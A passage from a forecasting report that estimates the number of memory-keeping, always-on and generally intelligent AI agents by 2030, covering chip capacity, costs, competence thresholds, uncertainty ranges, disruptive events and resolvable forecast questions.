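stock × duty cycle ≤ concurrent capacity left for always-on agents

In the earlier middle case for hardware, there is capacity for 35 to 180 million sessions for these agents at the end of 2030. This estimate assumes that a personal agent uses a model 1 per cent of the time, or about 14 minutes a day, and a business agent 10 per cent of the time.

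| Case | Sessions for personal agents | Sessions for business agents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 million | 2 million | 3 million |
| Middle | 9 million | 15 million | 24 million |
| High | 54 million | 100 million | 154 million |

The middle case fits within the estimated chip capacity. The high case fits only if capacity turns out near the top of its range or most agents run on smaller models. Business agents need most of the chips in every case, even though there are far fewer of them than personal agents, so a shortage would raise costs for businesses before it stopped people from using agents for simple tasks such as checking an inbox.

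A second estimate gives a lower limit. A post on 01.me forecasts that the world's chips will support 1.4 billion digital employees in 2030, each working 40 hours a week, which is equivalent to 333 million sessions running nonstop. That is just below the range of 350 million to 1.8 billion sessions used to calculate the 10 per cent share. However, the post's multipliers for chips and model efficiency give only about 950 million employees, or 230 million sessions. Even then, a tenth of the capacity would almost cover the middle case.

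The 10 per cent share could also be wrong. In June 2026, Codex produced 64 per cent of the tokens that OpenAI's enterprise customers got from Codex and ChatGPT combined, according to vLLM (2026). Agents can evidently take over most of a company's use of AI, but these are mainly programming sessions, which compete with always-on agents for the same chips and bring in more revenue. The assumption of 2.2-fold growth a year, meanwhile, may be too low. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom's shipments of Google's AI chips, measured by computing power, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, although a single quarter doesn't establish a trend.

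Cost limits the number of agents more than chip supply does. Zuckerberg has acknowledged that Muse's computing needs are one reason Meta hasn't launched it worldwide (*Meta’s AI Success Comes With a Catch*, from the investor newsletter Banyan Hill). At 2026 list prices, an agent that uses a top model 1 per cent of the time would cost at least $750 a year. IDC's forecast assumes a cost of about $68 per agent, or $68 billion a year to deliver all their tokens. Meta hopes to make Muse more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year, which would bring $750 down to $75. Meta could recover that from an American household, since it already earns several hundred dollars a year from each family that uses its apps. Recovering it would be much harder in most of the countries where the middle case needs people to own agents, so that case depends on at least one more large fall in costs. Meta can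 also ration use, since Muse's free tier is capped and plans with higher limits cost $20 and $100 a month (Engadget's *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse*).

### How much the competence bar matters

The number of persistent generally intelligent agents depends on the chance that a model on sale by the end of 2030 meets the bar set earlier, and on how many always-on agents use it. Trends in time horizons suggested that models would reach the bar in 2029 or 2030, but those dates relied on a guess about how far models' performance on other work lags behind their performance on software. The forecast puts the chance that such a model is on sale by the end of 2030 at 60 per cent.

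Metaculus forecasters give a similar estimate. Their median date for the first general AI system is 8 November 2030, and the middle half of their forecasts runs from March 2028 to October 2036. Their question differs slightly, since it requires a system to assemble the model car but not to have lasting memory. As of November 2026, AI models are still some way short of the bar. The six models that fell short of Epoch AI's standard for an employee included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two on its capabilities index.

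| Bar | Chance that a model on sale meets it | Always-on agents that use one | Number if it is met | Average outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose: median skilled adult on 80% of tasks | 80% | 50% | 520 million | 410 million |
| As set earlier: 90% of tasks and the delayed memory tests | 60% | 30% | 310 million | 190 million |
| Strict: 98% of tasks, the memory tests and the model car | 35% | 10% | 100 million | 36 million |

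The average under the loose bar is more than eleven times the average under the strict one. A stricter bar lowers the chance of success. It also means the first qualifying model arrives later and probably costs more, so fewer agents have moved to it by the end of 2030.

The averages are useful for planning but are poor predictions. Under the threshold set earlier in this report, there is a 40 per cent chance of no qualifying agents and a 60 per cent chance of tens of millions to billions. Hardly any plausible outcomes are close to the average of about 190 million. The median is lower, at about 70 million, because there is a 40 per cent chance of zero.

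Multiplying also treats demand and competence as independent. People would presumably want more agents if the agents were as capable as a skilled adult, so the true averages are probably somewhat higher.

### Which inputs matter most

This table changes one input at a time and keeps the others at their middle values, starting from 1.03 billion always-on agents.

| Input changed | Total at its low value | Total at its high value | High ÷ low |
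|---|---|---|---|
| Share of internet users who keep an agent | 330 million | 2.8 billion | 8.6 |
| Agents per owner | 830 million | 1.85 billion | 2.2 |
| Organisations' agents per worker | 900 million | 1.9 billion | 2.1 |
| Internet users | 1.0 billion | 1.1 billion | 1.1 |

The estimate is most sensitive to the share of people who keep an agent. A retention figure for Muse after six or twelve months would therefore improve it most. Better data on internet users would barely help. The figure for knowledge workers is doubtful, but using 1.4 billion instead of 1 billion would add only 60 million agents. Business agents could raise the total more than they could lower it, because a company that runs thousands adds far more than a company that runs none takes away.

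### How the uncertainties combine

The low case of 150 million requires every input to be low at once, and the chance of that is much less than one in ten. Suppose three factors each have a range whose top is ten times its bottom. The product of the three highs is then a thousand times the product of the three lows. But if the factors are independent, a high value for one will often be multiplied by a low value for another, so the errors partly cancel.

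On a logarithmic scale, each factor's range is one power of ten wide. If the logarithms follow bell curves, the widths combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

√(1² + 1² + 1²) = √3 ≈ 1.73, and 10^1.73 ≈ 54

The product is therefore uncertain across about 54-fold. If every pair of factors has a correlation of r, this becomes

width of the product's range = 10^√(3 + 6r)

The range is about 280-fold when r is 0.5 and the full thousandfold when r is 1. It shrinks if high values of one factor tend to go with low values of the others, and is 17-fold when r is −0.25.

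The number of agents per owner could rise or fall as the number of owners grows. If agents were very useful, more people would own one, each owner would run several, and their employers would use them too. But if a billion people have an agent, chips become scarcer and providers have more reason to limit each person to one. Newer owners are also likely to be more casual users who want fewer agents than the early enthusiasts.

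Applying the rule for independent factors to the one-at-a-time table gives an 80% range of about 320 million to 3.8 billion agents. Positive correlation between the factors should widen this range, mostly at the low end, because limited hardware constrains the high end.

People who forecast AI are often too sure of themselves as well. Carlini had asked readers for 90 per cent confidence intervals on 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. It was too early to grade the answers, but Carlini concluded from their spread, in *AI forecasting retrospective* (2025), that the readers were probably over-confident. Experts can be wrong too. Matthew Prince, who runs Cloudflare and can see the traffic himself, predicted in March 2026 that bots would not make up half of web traffic until the end of 2027, but Fortune (2026) reported in July that they already did. He underestimated how fast bot traffic would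 grow, which is a small reason not to lower the top of the range too much.

### Events that would break the trend

In Metaculus' *Will any regulatory body ban the deployment of AI agents* (2025), ten forecasters put the chance of a ban in at least one OECD country, however small, before 2030 at 28 per cent. Even a ban across the European Union would cover only about 7 per cent of the world's internet users, though a larger share of them than average could afford an agent.

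Regulators have so far changed the terms on which companies launch agents but have not stopped the launches. Before Meta launched Muse in Britain in November, the competition regulator obtained changes to Muse's terms and conditions, and Meta agreed to a voluntary monitoring scheme with the data protection regulator (The Paypers' *Meta brings Muse AI agent to the UK with retail partners* (2026)). There is perhaps a 10 per cent chance of a law that reduces the worldwide count by a fifth or more.

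A serious incident could lower the 2030 count, though the faults so far have been minor. According to The Paypers, Reuters reported that Muse sent a Meta employee a message containing random bank balances, and most of the problems in that report seem to have come from a bug that Meta has since fixed. If hijacked agents emptied thousands of bank accounts, the companies running them could switch off every agent the same day, and after 30 days none would count as active. After a shutdown in 2027, owners would have three years to come back, but one in November 2030 could sharply reduce the count and make it a poor measure of demand. A 20 per cent chance of an incident that leaves the 2030 total 30 per cent lower seems reasonable.

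**An investment collapse.** In the spring of 2026, traders on Polymarket's *AI bubble burst by...?* gave a 10 per cent chance that several measurable signs of a crash, such as a large supplier's share price falling by half, would appear together before the end of the year. A risk of 10 per cent a year compounds to 34 per cent over four years. But nine Metaculus forecasters gave a 70 per cent chance that the two largest AI laboratories will together have revenue of over $1 trillion a year in 2030. The estimate here for the chance of a collapse is 25 per cent.

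The chips that companies had already installed would keep running after a crash. Even if capacity grew only 1.5-fold a year, a tenth of it would provide 11 to 58 million sessions, and the middle case needs 24 million. But companies would withdraw free agents that lose money, which could easily halve the total.

If these three events are independent, there is a 46 per cent chance that at least one happens by the end of 2030. If all three happened, the middle case would fall to about 290 million agents.

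**Much faster AI progress.** According to a summary by Globaia, METR saw no clear bottleneck to AI progress in algorithms, computing or data over the next 12 months, and thought the risk of further acceleration significant. METR changed its mind about those bottlenecks several times during the study. Suppose there is a 25 per cent chance that progress will be much faster than the trends assume. If it is, the chance of meeting the competence bar would rise from 60 to perhaps 90 per cent, and top-quality agents would become cheap sooner. The effect on the always-on count is less obvious, because better agents would attract more owners but one very capable agent could replace five specialists. Doubling the middle case to 2 billion is a fair guess.

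Allowing for these events and for correlation gives the final estimates. The ranges should contain the true number about four times in five.

| Count | End of 2026 | End of 2030, central estimate | End of 2030, range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory-keeping assistants | 1 billion | 4.5 billion | 1.5 to 12 billion |
| Always-on agents | 27 million | 1 billion | 200 million to 4 billion |
| Persistent generally intelligent agents | Probably none | 70 million | 0 to 1.4 billion |
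| Self-supporting agents | Under 1,000 | 30,000 | 1,000 to 1 million |

### Questions that an umpire could settle

A forecast is easier to check when it is written as a question with a deadline. Such questions usually fail because the data never appears. For *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026), Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues had an expert check 100 questions written by AI agents. Three had no valid answer, one because a government shutdown halted data collection and two because the named source didn't publish the figure. Metaculus has historically annulled about 8 per cent of its questions. Questions about agent numbers are at particular risk, since OpenAI has already stopped publishing ChatGPT's monthly users.

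It helps to name a fallback source for resolving the question. Polymarket's *Will ChatGPT reach 1B monthly active users in 2025* relied first on OpenAI's own statements, and otherwise on a consensus of analytics firms, company filings and reputable media. The wording should also describe what the product does, because companies may call it something else by 2030. Traders in a play-money market on Mantic's *“Agents” and “AGI” will be outdated terms* put a 27 per cent chance on the word "agents" having fallen out of wide use by then.

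| Question | Source | Counting rule | Chance of yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will Muse, or its successor, have at least 100 million weekly users by 31 December 2027? | Meta's results and filings; otherwise Sensor Tower or a similar firm | People who use it in a week, not accounts or downloads | 35% |
| Will there be at least 1 billion always-on agents in December 2030? | Latest company figures for the ten largest products, added together; otherwise analytics firms | One per separately kept memory that can start work by itself and has acted outside that memory in the past 30 days | 40% |
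| Will an always-on agent on general sale meet the competence bar by 31 December 2030? | A published test by an independent evaluator, such as METR or Epoch AI | At least the median skilled adult on 90% of 100 or more kinds of non-physical task, plus the delayed memory tests | 45% |
| Will at least 1,000 agents support themselves throughout the last quarter of 2030? | A public audit or payment records | Sales to outsiders cover model, hosting and tool costs; gifts and payments between agents don't count | 15% |

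The last three probabilities are lower than the model's estimates because each requires both that the event happens and that somebody publishes evidence of it. The difference is largest for self-supporting agents, whose owners have little reason to open their accounts to an auditor.

Neither Metaculus nor Manifold appears to have a live question on how many agents there will be. Metaculus comes closest with its AI Diffusion Index, a set of 21 questions about how quickly society will take up AI through 2030. In Metaculus' *What percent of U.S. remote workers will delegate complex (>1hr independent tasks)*, 19 forecasters expected 84 per cent of those workers to hand AI an hour-long task at least three times a week in 2030. There could still be only 0.15 always-on business agents per worker, since people can delegate a task to a session that keeps no memory afterwards. Accrue lists an open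 Manifold market on economically self-sufficient agents, though such markets tend to be small.

If the estimate is wrong, the earliest sign will come from the Muse question. If Muse has fewer than 30 million weekly users at the end of 2027, and no rival has done much better, it would be sensible to cut the assumed share of internet users who keep an agent from 10 to 4 per cent. That alone would lower the central estimate for always-on agents to about 500 million.
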